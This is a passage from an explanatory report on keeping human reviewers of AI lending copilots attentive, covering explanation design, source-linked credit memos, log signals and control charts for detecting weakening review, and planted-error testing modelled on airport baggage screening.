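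Two of the same researchers, Lu and Zhang, found that explanations work best alongside a full file. In their two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?*, evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only a large volume of information or only the machine's explanations. With both, they significantly reduced defaults compared with the machine alone, and the gap between men and women shrank. Lu and Zhang attribute this to "active rethinking", in which evaluators notice an unexpected factor in the explanation and connect it with other facts they had overlooked.

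One recommendation is to leave borderline cases to the machine and have people correct its errors on files that fit no clear pattern. This agrees with the car-loan experiment, in which the automated system did best just below the lender's limits. Reviewers need time to read the files, so a lender that shortens them to speed up review may remove the information that makes the explanations useful.

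### When an explanation hides the error

An experiment for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had less favourable results. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 UK adults, who were consumers rather than underwriters. Each participant reviewed an algorithm's decisions on five invented credit card applications and chose whether to accept or challenge each one. Two of the decisions were correct and three were mistaken rejections.

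Participants saw one of four explanations at random. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had not used. The second listed only the factors it had used, with their importance. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives the share of correct judgements with the first explanation and how much that share differed, in percentage points, with each of the others.

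| | All data | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| A relevant factor ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |

The best explanation depended on the error. A short list of factors made it slightly easier to notice a debt collection account that the applicant did not have, but it made people less likely to object when the algorithm ignored an income of £280,000, even though everyone could see the applicant's profile. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the algorithm's logic check whether it followed that logic and stop asking whether the logic is sound, but they did not test this directly.

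With the full data list, 72% of people were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. The other explanations, which showed more of the algorithm's workings, raised this by 4 to 6 points but lowered accuracy. A lender that asks reviewers which screen they prefer could easily choose one that lowers accuracy.

Underwriters know more about credit than the public, and they rarely face a tool that is wrong in three files out of five. The experiment also included no wrong approvals. Still, it suggests a way to reconcile the findings. The evaluators in Lu and Zhang's study did well with explanations when they also had plenty of other information, while the consumers did worse when the explanation narrowed their attention to the factors the tool used. A sensible layout would show the tool's main reasons alongside the whole application and mark the data it ignored, though none of these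 experiments tested exactly that layout.

The review screen should show the AI's reasons without requiring a click. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked people to act as lenders using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised female or non-white borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But participants whose bonuses depended on repayment asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these improved their accuracy.

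### Tying each statement in a memo to a document

The explanation for a generated credit memo should show where each statement came from, because that is the reviewer's first question. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A link that opens the right page of the tax return, with the figure highlighted, makes checking easier than a list of files at the end of the memo.

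For the bakery, the source check might look like this:

| Statement in the draft | Source given | What the reviewer finds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $96,000 a year is available for debt payments | Tax return | The figure matches, but $18,000 is an insurance payout | Correct it to $78,000 |
| Debt payments will be $75,000 a year | List of debts and proposed terms | The sum is right | Accept |
| The ratio is 1.28 | Calculated from the two figures above | The corrected ratio is 1.04 | Rerun the recommendation |
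| The first shop has a secure location | None | The lease ends in fourteen months | Rewrite and ask about renewal |

The first row shows the main weakness of source links, since a reviewer can confirm the figure without noticing the payout. The form should therefore ask what the figure includes and whether it will recur, because a ticked "verified" box records neither. *Structured Debate Improves Corporate Credit Reasoning in Financial AI* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents systems that write structured reasoning from non-financial evidence about companies. To check descriptive claims like these, the reviewer has to read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the conclusion.

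It also helps to show who supplied each fact. The screens in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) have a column that distinguishes credit reporting agency data from applicant-provided income. A lending copilot could do the same, so the reviewer knows which figures come only from the borrower.

A reviewer who only checks the memo's claims against the documents won't find what the memo leaves out. She also needs a list of every document in the file, showing where the memo uses each one. If the software marks the lease as not cited, she knows to open it. This list is easy to produce, but it will miss any document that nobody uploaded, so the lender also needs a standard list of what a file should contain.

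Checking every fact in a memo takes too long. At 30 seconds each, 40 figures take 20 minutes, and a reviewer who has to tick 40 boxes will soon tick them without looking. The lender can instead require checks only on facts that could change the decision. With payments of $75,000 and a minimum ratio of 1.25, the bakery needs $93,750 a year. The copilot's figure is only $2,250 above that, so it needs a full check, because an error of 2.4% would reverse the result. Software can calculate such margins for every file. These margins don't account for errors in the facts that determine the payments or the policy limit, so the reviewer should check those facts too.

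### Balancing the effort of accepting and overriding

Many review screens may let people accept the copilot's recommendation with one click but require a written justification and a manager's approval to override it. Suppose the paperwork takes 20 minutes and a reviewer thinks correcting a small mistake is worth 25 minutes of effort. She will override only when she is more than 80% sure the copilot is wrong. Otherwise she will accept the recommendation, and the lender will count her as agreeing with it.

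Making overrides effortless also has risks. The slider that Costello and colleagues gave suppliers helped with some customers and hurt with others. Lenders have good reasons to ask for evidence when a loan officer wants to approve something the copilot would decline.

A lender can narrow the gap in effort between accepting and overriding the copilot's recommendation by asking for a short reason in both cases. To accept, the reviewer names the document most likely to change the decision and says why it doesn't. To override, she names the fact that the copilot missed or misread. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which asking people why an AI suggestion might be wrong significantly reduced overreliance. People also found the most effective steps the most frustrating.

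If the question adds a minute to a review that already takes 23, the reviewer finishes about 17 files a day instead of 18. *ReflectEd* (2025), a study of learners, gives a rough idea of how much time more demanding prompts add. Its deeper reflection prompts took 228 seconds on average, compared with 180 for ordinary ones. In lending, the likely problem is that reviewers will paste boilerplate such as "lease reviewed, no concerns" into every file. A short question on the files that matter most may produce better answers than a long form on all of them.

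Reviewers should also be able to correct an input and rerun the recommendation, in addition to accepting or overriding it. The software should keep the original figure and every later attempt, to guard against manipulation like that at the European bank described earlier.

### Whether forced reflection keeps working

A prompt that makes someone think in the first week may be routine by the sixth month. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 (18.6%) dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the tool.

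The more encouraging results are for humility and reflection rather than caught errors, and they come from people who did not have to read the same form on thousands of loan files. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a reflective conversation with an AI raised people's scores on a humility scale, and the effect was just as large after 14 days. Actors in *Stop Writing for Me* (2026) used an AI that asked questions about their characters, and after losing access to it they reported that they still tended to ask themselves similar questions (4.87 on a 7-point scale). In *ReflectEd*, learners given deeper prompts reached 2.89 on a four-level measure of reflection on the fifth day, compared with 2.20 for the others.

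Wang and Baiocchi offer a way to measure how the effect of assistance changes with use. They separate the immediate effect, on people who have never had the assistance before, from the habituation effect, which is the difference between long-standing and first-time users at the same moment. The two add up to the total effect. A lender could measure both for a new prompt by introducing it to randomly chosen reviewers at different dates. Suppose the catch rate in month six is 40% among reviewers who have never seen the prompt, 55% among those seeing it for the first time and 45% among those who have used it since January. The immediate effect is then 15 percentage points, the habituation effect is −10 points and the total effect is 5 points.

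In that case, the lender might use the prompt on fewer files, change the question, or add planted errors to keep reviewers alert. If the lender tested the prompt only in January, it would keep expecting a gain of 15 points.

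## Reading the logs for signs of weakening review

Even a lender with a well-designed review step needs to check whether people still use it as intended six months later. Logs are the natural place to look first because the software can record what reviewers do on every file at almost no cost. They record only behaviour, so they can show that nobody opened a bakery's lease but not that the recommendation to lend to it was wrong.

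### What to record

The log should keep each event with its time. For every file, the lender needs:

- the copilot's recommendation, the inputs behind it and the version of the tool
- the loan type, the reviewer and the number of files waiting in her queue
- when she opened the file, which source documents she opened and when she decided
- every change to an input and every rerun, including the ones she abandoned
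- the drafted memo and the final one
- the decision, the reason for it and any escalation to a senior colleague

The tool version and the queue are easy to leave out of the logs, but without them the lender can't later tell a change in its reviewers from a change in the tool or the workload.

Override reasons need some structure so that they can be counted. *Model Management Best Practices*, from the American credit-scoring company FICO, recommends a reason code for every override and advises against vague codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous". A code like "income will not recur" can go with a line of free text that identifies the income as an insurance payout.

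### Six signals and their innocent explanations

| Signal | What weakening review would look like | Innocent change that would look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, by loan type and reviewer | The rate falls while the tool and the loans stay the same | The tool improved, or reviewers stopped overriding correct recommendations |
| Time on file | Reviewers decide more files in less time than the required checks take | Better source links made the checks quicker |
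| Source documents opened | Reviewers open the lease or tax return on fewer files before deciding | The screen now displays the relevant page |
| Edits to drafted memos | More drafts go through with no change to a figure or conclusion | The tool writes better drafts |
| Repeated wording in reasons | The same sentence turns up on unrelated files | The lender introduced standard phrases |
| Escalations | Fewer unusual files reach a senior colleague | Reviewers gained experience, or authority to decide more themselves |

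Deloitte's article *AI Workforce Transformation* recommends tracking override rates, escalation frequency and the quality of reviewers' challenges to the tool. It also treats sparse or formulaic reasons as a warning sign, but it gives no data linking any of these signals to missed errors. The case for the other signals is based on reasoning about how a review works. A lender should treat all six as prompts to investigate.

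The record of opened documents is probably the most useful, because it comes closest to measuring workflow drift directly. If the procedure requires the reviewer to read the lease and the log shows that she never opened it, she didn't follow the procedure, unless she saw the lease some other way. A log showing that she opened the lease is much weaker evidence that she followed the procedure, since she may not have read it. The order of events also matters, because a reviewer who opens the lease a minute after recording her decision is only completing the paperwork.

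Average time on file can hide very short reviews. Ten files at 21 minutes each have the same average as five at 2 minutes and five at 40. A count of the files that reviewers decided faster than anyone could do the required checks is more informative. In the earlier example, tracing the cash figure and reading the lease took 15 minutes, so a decision after 4 minutes can't have included both. Long times are weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have left the file open during a break. Even when reviewers do put in extra effort, it may achieve little, as it did for the recruiters with the weaker tool in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

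A count of edits should separate factual corrections, such as changing $96,000 to $78,000, from stylistic changes, such as replacing "secure location" with "good location", because a reviewer who no longer checks figures may still polish sentences. Software can also compare each reason a reviewer writes with that reviewer's last 50 and report the share that are nearly identical. The share of reasons that mention a fact specific to the file, such as the month the lease ends, is a better measure but harder to automate.

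A fall in escalations is worrying mainly when the number of unusual files has not fallen with it. The lender can identify unusual files from facts in the application, such as a second location or a gap in income, and calculate the share that reviewers escalate. A rise in escalations can also be a bad sign, because reviewers who are short of time or afraid of blame may pass on files they could have decided.

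A single innocent change can move several signals at once, so a shift in all of them does not prove that review has weakened. A new screen that shows each figure beside its source page would cut both the time on file and the number of documents opened. A higher quota would do the same, for a worse reason. The lender should therefore mark tool updates, screen changes and new quotas on the same timeline as the signals. A drop in the week of an update suggests the update caused it, while a slow decline over months with no such event looks more like drift. Even then, the cause may remain unclear, as it did in Yu and colleagues' study of code reviewers.

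### Why the override rate alone misleads

The override rate mixes two kinds of behaviour:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false override rate.

The lender observes the left side of the equation but needs further testing to learn any of the three rates on the right, so very different reviews can produce the same figure. The table shows three invented months, each with 1,000 recommendations.

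| | Starting point | Checking gets worse | The tool gets better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers corrected | 30 | 10 | 12 |
| False overrides | 50 | 70 | 28 |
| Override rate | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Final decisions that were wrong | 70 | 110 | 36 |

The override rate stays at 8% when checking gets worse, even though reviewers now miss 40 errors instead of 20. If the tool improves instead, the rate halves while reviewers remain as good at catching errors as before. A manager who watched only the override rate would overlook the decline in checking and investigate the improvement in the tool.

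The override rate limits how many of the copilot's errors reviewers could have caught. If the copilot is wrong in 50 files and reviewers override only 30, they have missed at least 20 errors, even if every override was right. So an override rate below a reliable estimate of the tool's error rate is evidence of missed errors. A higher rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching the errors, since at 8% they might have caught all 50 or none.

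A change in the mix of loans can also change the overall override rate. Suppose reviewers override 4% of recommendations on 600 simple loans and 14% on 400 complex ones, for a total of 80 overrides, or 8%. If the next month brings 800 simple loans and 200 complex ones, the same rates produce 60 overrides, or 6%. A shift toward complex loans can hide a decline in overrides. With 400 simple loans and 600 complex ones, the overall rate stays at 8% even if the rate on complex loans drops from 14% to 10.7%. The lender therefore needs the override rate for each loan type.

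A lender should also separate overrides by direction. The Open Risk Manual, a wiki on risk management, defines a high-side override as declining an applicant the tool would accept, and a low-side override as accepting one it would decline. A reviewer under sales pressure may make more low-side overrides and fewer high-side ones, leaving her total number of overrides unchanged. High-side overrides leave no repayment record, so where there are many, FICO suggests approving a small portion of those applicants and seeing how their loans perform.

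Comparing reviewers' override rates takes more files than most lenders expect. If 20 reviewers each handle 50 similar files a month and have the same underlying override rate of 8%, at least one of them will override 16% or more by chance in more than half of months. The comparison also works only if the lender assigns files at random, because otherwise the most trusted reviewer often gets the hardest cases.

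### Deloitte's hypothetical bank

Deloitte describes an underwriting team that uses an agentic system to recommend approval or referral on personal loans. Over eighteen months the team's override rate falls sharply. The system's accuracy stays the same and nothing triggers an alert. A later review finds that the analysts had gradually stopped judging unusual cases for themselves, including those in a segment where human reviewers used to catch a recurring bias.

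Deloitte calls its scenario of a hypothetical bank "illustrative" and gives no numbers, so the example can't show how often or how quickly review weakens. It is still useful practice in reading logs, because the tool's steady accuracy seems to rule out the innocent explanation that the tool got better.

Another innocent explanation for a falling override rate is that analysts have learned to leave correct recommendations alone. Suppose the team's override rate fell from 8% to 3%, with 50 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 throughout, and that analysts caught 60% of the wrong ones at the start. The 30 remaining overrides per 1,000 could be 10 catches and 20 false overrides, which would mean the catch rate fell to 20%. They could also be 28 catches and 2 false overrides, which would mean it barely changed. Only the later review can show which happened at Deloitte's bank.

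### What supervisors have asked lenders to track

Bank supervisors were concerned with credit-score overrides long before copilots, mostly because they feared too many of them. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, told management to review reports on how overrides performed and listed excessive overrides among the problems examiners had found. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) is a chapter of the US deposit insurer's credit-card examination manual, with text from March 2007. It tells examiners to review the number and types of overrides, verify that management reads the override reports and tracks performance, and determine whether overrides have affected loan quality. It also warns that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score.

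American guidance has since become less detailed on this point. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 bulletin on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the three agencies issued jointly that day, discusses model monitoring but doesn't mention overrides. It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover the drafting tools or agents described earlier.

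EU law is more specific for banks that use their own rating models to calculate capital. Article 172(3) of the capital rules, which the EBA quotes in its published questions and answers, requires these banks to document each override and the person responsible. They must then analyse how the overridden loans perform, both overall and for each person responsible. Open Risk Manual's *Human Judgement* adds, apparently from EBA guidelines, that banks should monitor override rates by segment and compare how well the model predicts risk before and after overrides. If overrides make the predictions significantly worse, the bank should correct how staff use them.

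A good way for a bank to detect false overrides is to rank last year's loans once by the model's original rating and once by the final rating, then see which ranking better separates the borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. This before-and-after comparison is a poor way to detect overreliance, because the two ratings are identical when a reviewer accepts a bad recommendation. A team that made ten excellent overrides and missed 40 errors would do well on this test. The results also arrive late, since defaults can take years.

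### A control chart for slow decline

An override rate varies from month to month by chance, so a lender needs a rule for when a change is large enough to investigate. A control chart provides one by plotting the rate against a baseline, with limits around the baseline set by how much the rate would vary by chance.

Take a baseline of 8% and 1,000 files a month. SigmaZone, a maker of statistical software, gives the standard deviation of a proportion as

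√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.08 × 0.92 / 1,000) = 0.0086, or 0.86 percentage points,

where p is the baseline rate and n is the number of files. SAS's *PCHART Statement*, the manual for another statistics package, sets the limits at three standard deviations by default. The lower limit is then

8% − 3 × 0.86 points = about 5.4%.

Suppose the true override rate falls by 0.15 percentage points a month as reviewers check less. It reaches 5.45% in month 17, just inside the limit. The chart doesn't give a signal until month 18, when the rate has fallen by a third, to 5.30%.

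This chart is slow because it judges each month separately, so seventeen months of decline count for nothing as long as none of them crosses the line. A cumulative-sum chart adds the shortfalls together. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, university notes on quality control, gives the detection of a gradual shift as its main use. For a falling rate, the calculation each month is

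y = (baseline − this month's rate) / standard deviation

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + y − k).

The allowance k keeps small random dips from building up. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends setting k to half the shift the user wants to detect quickly, so k is 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. The chart signals when the sum passes a threshold, here 5 standard deviations.

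| Month | Override rate | Standard deviations below baseline (y) | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.85% | 0.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.55% | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 7.25% | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 6.95% | 1.22 | 1.87 |
| 9 | 6.65% | 1.57 | 3.84 |
| 10 | 6.50% | 1.75 | 5.09 |

The sum passes 5 in month 10, eight months before the first chart signals a decline. It was last at zero in month 2, which is roughly when the decline began.

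These figures leave out random variation, which is much larger than the monthly decline (0.86 points against 0.15) and would often push the rate below 5.4% early. A rough calculation suggests that the three-standard-deviation chart would signal by month 13 about half the time, so the cumulative sum would usually lead by less than eight months.

For a sudden change, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of points that each chart needs, when it watches for both rises and falls:

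| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation chart | Cumulative-sum chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every signal is a false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

At one point a month, 44 points take more than three and a half years. The cumulative sum detects small shifts much faster and gives fewer false alarms. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for large shifts, so users often run both, according to the chapter. The chapter also describes a "headstart", which means starting the sum at half the threshold after a process has been stopped and adjusted. This cuts the average wait to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from about 10 points to 6, but false alarms come every 430 points on average instead of every 465. A lender could use a headstart after retraining its reviewers, to find out sooner if the problem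 has returned.

The ordinary chart is less able to detect a decline when volumes are small. At 250 files a month, the lower limit drops to about 2.9%, and the same steady decline would take 35 months to cross it. For one reviewer with 50 files a month, the calculated limit is below zero, so she could stop overriding entirely without triggering an alarm. The lender can pool several months of her files or track a team instead. Running many charts increases the number of false alarms. Tracking six signals for each of ten loan types requires 60 charts, which together would produce a false alarm about every six months.

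The baseline matters as much as the formula. FDIC examiners' guidance allows for a temporary rise in overrides after a new system starts, until people have reasonable confidence in it. A baseline set during such a rise would be too high, and the later return to normal would look like drift. Constantly updating the baseline is worse. If the lender compares each month with the average of the previous twelve, a rate that falls by 0.15 points a month is always about one point below that average, well inside the limit, and the ordinary chart may not flag the decline for years. It is better to fix the baseline and reset it only after a documented change to the tool or the loans. None of this helps if reviewers were already checking poorly when the lender set the baseline.

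### What happens when reviewers get an override target

Deloitte advises banks to treat persistently low challenge rates as a governance warning, not a sign of efficiency. That is sensible, but a manager may respond by setting a minimum challenge rate, which reviewers can meet without checking anything.

Suppose a team overrides 30 of 1,000 recommendations, with 10 catches and 20 false overrides, and misses 40 errors. Management then requires an override rate of 8%, so the reviewers override another 50 files chosen more or less at random. Only about 2 of the 50 contain an error. The team now meets the 8% target, but the number of wrong decisions has risen from 60 to about 106.

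Reviewers with an override target could meet it with trivial changes, such as cutting a bakery's loan from $250,000 to $249,000. These would do less damage than large unwarranted changes but be harder to detect. The lender can spot them by recording the size of each change and checking whether small ones cluster at the end of the month.

Setting a maximum override rate also causes problems. BankersOnline, a trade site, answered a question about a rumour that examiners look for possible discrimination when a lender overrides more than 10% of its credit scores. It said that informal talk supported the rumour but the written examination procedures contained no such rule. A lender that adopts a maximum like this gives a reviewer who is near it a reason to accept recommendations she believes are wrong.

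She may also change the inputs until the tool recommends what she wants, as loan officers did at the European bank that allowed no overrides. Better Regulation's *Human judgement in the application of risk parameters* (2017) reproduces European rules that distinguish overrides of a model's inputs from overrides of its outputs. A log that counts only output overrides would show this reviewer agreeing with the tool.

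A high override rate may reflect a problem with the tool more than with the people using it. The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second Review Process* suggests that frequent overrides indicate a mismatch between the scoring system and the lender's credit policy or objectives. If reviewers keep overriding the copilot because it ignores lease terms, a cap on overrides would hide the best evidence of the fault. The same paper warns that inconsistent overrides could amount to unlawful discrimination, so there is reason to check who receives them even when the total looks normal.

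The other signals are just as easy to game. A reviewer who knows her manager counts minutes can leave the file open while she does something else. She can click through every document without reading it, or have a chatbot reword the same reason over and over. Reviewers should know what the lender logs, but their pay and rankings shouldn't depend on the counts. If a team's signals change, the lender can test a sample of the team's files for missed errors before drawing conclusions about the reviewers.

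## Testing reviewers with planted errors and blind re-review

A lender can't measure the catch rate from logs, because it needs files that it knows contain errors. It can plant errors in test files, or find real ones by having a second person reassess past decisions. It can also temporarily remove the copilot to see what reviewers find without it. Most of the published evidence on such tests comes from airports and forensic laboratories.

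### Building a planted-error test

The planted errors should resemble mistakes that have already caused trouble, which the lender can collect from complaints, look-backs and early defaults. For loans like the bakery's, the list might be:

| Type of error | Planted version | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Misread figure | The tax return shows $69,000 and the draft says $96,000 | The reviewer corrects the figure |
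| Right figure, wrong meaning | The cash flow includes an $18,000 insurance payout | She removes it or asks whether it will recur |
| Missing fact | The memo never mentions that the lease is about to end | She raises the lease |
| Unsupported claim | The memo says the landlord has agreed to renew, but no document shows it | She asks for evidence |
| Wrong decline | The copilot counts one debt twice and recommends rejection | She removes the duplicate |

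The lender also needs test files with no errors, to measure false overrides. Without them, a reviewer who rejected everything doubtful could get a perfect score. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that a forensic laboratory in Houston mixed its tests in this way. The laboratory submitted 317 disguised cases to its own analysts, 89 negative and 228 positive at five different concentrations.

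The easiest way to make a convincing test file is to copy a closed loan, change every identifying detail, run the copilot on it and insert the error in the output. Before the test, two experienced underwriters should assess the file without the copilot. If neither notices the problem, the file is too hard to be a fair test of overreliance.

The lender should plant errors in fictional applications rather than live ones, because a missed error in a live application could affect the decision on a real person's loan. Each fictional applicant needs a stored credit report and a hidden marker that stops the software from contacting a credit bureau, sending letters, paying out money or adding the file to the data used to monitor and train models. A careful reviewer may phone the applicant or the landlord, so someone has to be ready to answer.

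Test files must also arrive in the normal way. At the Houston laboratory, case managers act as intermediaries between the people who request tests and the analysts who do them. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls such a system a precondition for blind testing. A lender can send test files through the software or coordinator that already assigns files. The test files should reach randomly chosen reviewers at random times, including the end of a busy day.

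The lender should write the scoring rules before the test begins. A reviewer who sends the file to a senior colleague with the right question about the insurance payout has caught the error, but rejecting the bakery because she dislikes the location doesn't count, even though it changes the decision.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose a team catches 54 of 60 planted errors in January and 42 of 60 in September, a fall from 90% to 70%. A standard test compares the fall with the variation that chance alone would produce:

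z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of planted errors, and p is the catch rate for both rounds combined, 96 / 120 = 0.8. The result is 0.20 / 0.073, or about 2.7. If the true catch rate had not changed, a gap this large would appear about 6 times in 1,000.

With 20 errors in each round, the same percentages mean 18 catches and then 14. That gives a z of about 1.6, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 11 times in 100. The result is inconclusive. It doesn't show that nothing changed, because with so few errors the usual cut-off (z of 1.96) would miss a real fall from 90% to 70% about two times in three.

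The number needed depends mostly on the size of the fall. These figures give an approximately 80% chance of detecting it:

| Fall in the true catch rate | Planted errors needed in each round |
|---|---|
| 60% to 20% | 22 |
| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 60% to 50% | 390 |

A test of practical size can therefore detect a collapse like the one at the invented lender described at the start, but not a modest decline. Reviewing 60 files at 21 minutes each takes 21 hours, plus the time needed to build them. Giving the same six files to ten reviewers takes less work than building 60, but it provides less information because one unusually easy file would affect ten results.

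The formula also assumes that the two rounds are equally hard. The lender can build all 120 files at once, pair them by type and difficulty, and randomly assign one file from each pair to each round.

### What airport screening shows

Airports have tested baggage screeners with planted threats for years, using software called threat image projection. It adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees something suspicious, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again with the image removed.

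The largest analysis, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The researchers checked whether the screeners' scores were valid by comparing them with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags.

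Screeners who found more planted images also found more of the smuggled items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a smuggled item. For a screener with the average success rate of 79%, that would mean a rate of about 85%. This is good evidence that planted tests measure the ability to find real items, though it comes from people looking for objects in pictures.

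But screeners scored higher on planted images than in the covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who finds 90% of planted images to find 90% of actual threats. A lender should likewise use its test score to track change, not to estimate how many real errors reach borrowers.

Difficulty had a much larger effect than the differences between screeners. By the study's estimates, a screener with a 90% chance of finding an item in the easiest covert tests would have about a 52% chance in the hardest. A team tested first on easy cases and later on an even mix of easy and hard ones would drop from 90% to about 71% without becoming less attentive. That drop nearly matches the fall from 54 catches to 42, and the z of 2.7 would not rule out harder cases as the cause.

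The average score at the airport rose over the four years, and Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year. A lender can check for recognition by including some new test files in every round. If reviewers do much better on the old files, they probably recognise them. Familiarity can't explain a fall in scores, so a fall is easier to interpret than a rise.

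Some planted images also look artificial. Buser and colleagues cite research in which screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that this could undermine the method. In lending, a planted file might stand out because the tax return has suspiciously round figures or the applicant has no trace online. After each round, the lender can ask reviewers which files they thought were tests and check whether they identify the planted ones more often than they would by guessing.

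American airport security shows how a testing programme can fail for administrative reasons. *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), says that managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) must check planted-image scores every month and send low scorers for retraining. The agency also runs roughly 6,500 covert tests a year at three levels of difficulty. But GAO found that some airports had not reported their planted-image results, and that the TSA had judged the pass rates from one covert programme unreliable. GAO later recommended that the agency examine what affects the secrecy and consistency of the tests its airport staff run, HSToday reports. A lender has reason not to let managers run the tests that score their own teams.

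Undercover inspectors from the TSA's parent department once got weapons or explosive materials past screeners 95% of the time, according to an ABC News report cited by Good Morning America. Neither report gives planted-image scores, so it is unclear from them whether such scores had given any warning.

### The advice banks are getting

In June 2026, *Another potential AI problem*, an article in the trade newspaper American Banker, discussed testing reviewers with planted errors and warned that bored reviewers stop noticing AI agents' mistakes. Its figures call for some caution.

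Wolters Kluwer, which sells software and services to banks, surveyed 230 US bank professionals for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). In April, 34% chose automation bias as the human factor that most threatened their AI safety framework, ahead of misaligned incentives (27%), a skills gap (21%) and unauthorised AI tools (17%). The unrounded percentages match 78, 62, 49 and 39 answers, which add up to 228, not 230. The result shows what bankers worry about, but the survey did not measure whether their reviewers were missing errors.

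The article's most striking numbers come from a hypothetical case offered by Patrick Hall of George Washington University, in which an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person spends 11 hours verifying them. His "one-in-a-million error" is a figure of speech, far below the error rates that matter for most loan files.

Leigh Coney, a consultant, recommends planting errors periodically, tracking who notices them and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Arizent's *Leigh Coney*, a short profile, describes him as the founder of a firm that builds AI systems for wealth and investment companies. His advice is sensible, but the article gives no results from a bank that has tried it, and the evidence supporting it comes from airports.

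Coney also proposes asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check the AI's work. These ratings are easy to use with planted errors. If reviewers who missed an error were 90% sure the file was sound, the lender can't rely on them to ask for help when they need it.

### Keeping reviewers' trust

Lenders should tell reviewers that tests take place, what happens to the results and who sees them, but not which files are tests. The airport screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew the system was monitoring them. If the programme were secret, reviewers would probably discover it once someone recognised a test file, and they might then suspect that every unusual applicant was fictional.

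Individual scores are too imprecise to justify penalties. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors will still miss at least two out of five planted ones about a quarter of the time. Buser and colleagues measured this imprecision using reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. While average scores were below 90%, about 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression or for comparing groups. Decisions that affect a person's job need a reliability of at least 0.8, and preferably more than 0.9. In the first half-year, it took 159 images to reach 0.8 and 357 to reach 0.9.

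Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, likewise recommend pooling the data and using a large set of representative items. A loan reviewer who handles 50 files a month, 3% of them with planted errors, would need more than five years to see 100 such files. The lender should therefore score teams, and use an individual's misses to train that reviewer rather than to rank reviewers.

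Debriefing works best soon after the decision, while the reviewer still remembers the file. The lender shows her the error and the page that would have revealed it, and asks what happened. She may never have opened the document, or she may have seen the payout and assumed someone had already dealt with it. If colleagues have not yet received the same file, the debriefing has to wait.

Planted errors may also improve attention, because they make errors less rare. Suppose the copilot is wrong in 1% of 1,000 files and the lender adds 30 planted errors. A reviewer who checks 15 files a day would then get a file with an error about every two working days instead of every seven. Airports use planted images partly for this reason, typically in 1% to 4% of bags.

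Reviewers may catch a higher share of errors while a lender is planting them than at other times, so a lender that tests for one week and then stops learns little about the other 51 weeks. Planting errors at a low, steady rate avoids this problem. False reassurance is harder to prevent. Buser and colleagues note that baggage screeners who see threats only as planted images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that no planted image was present.

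Fatigue is another reason to spread the tests out. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study of planted images at checkpoints in which detection fell after ten minutes under a high workload. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed position about every 20 minutes, whereas loan reviewers may read files all day.

### Blind re-review of accepted recommendations

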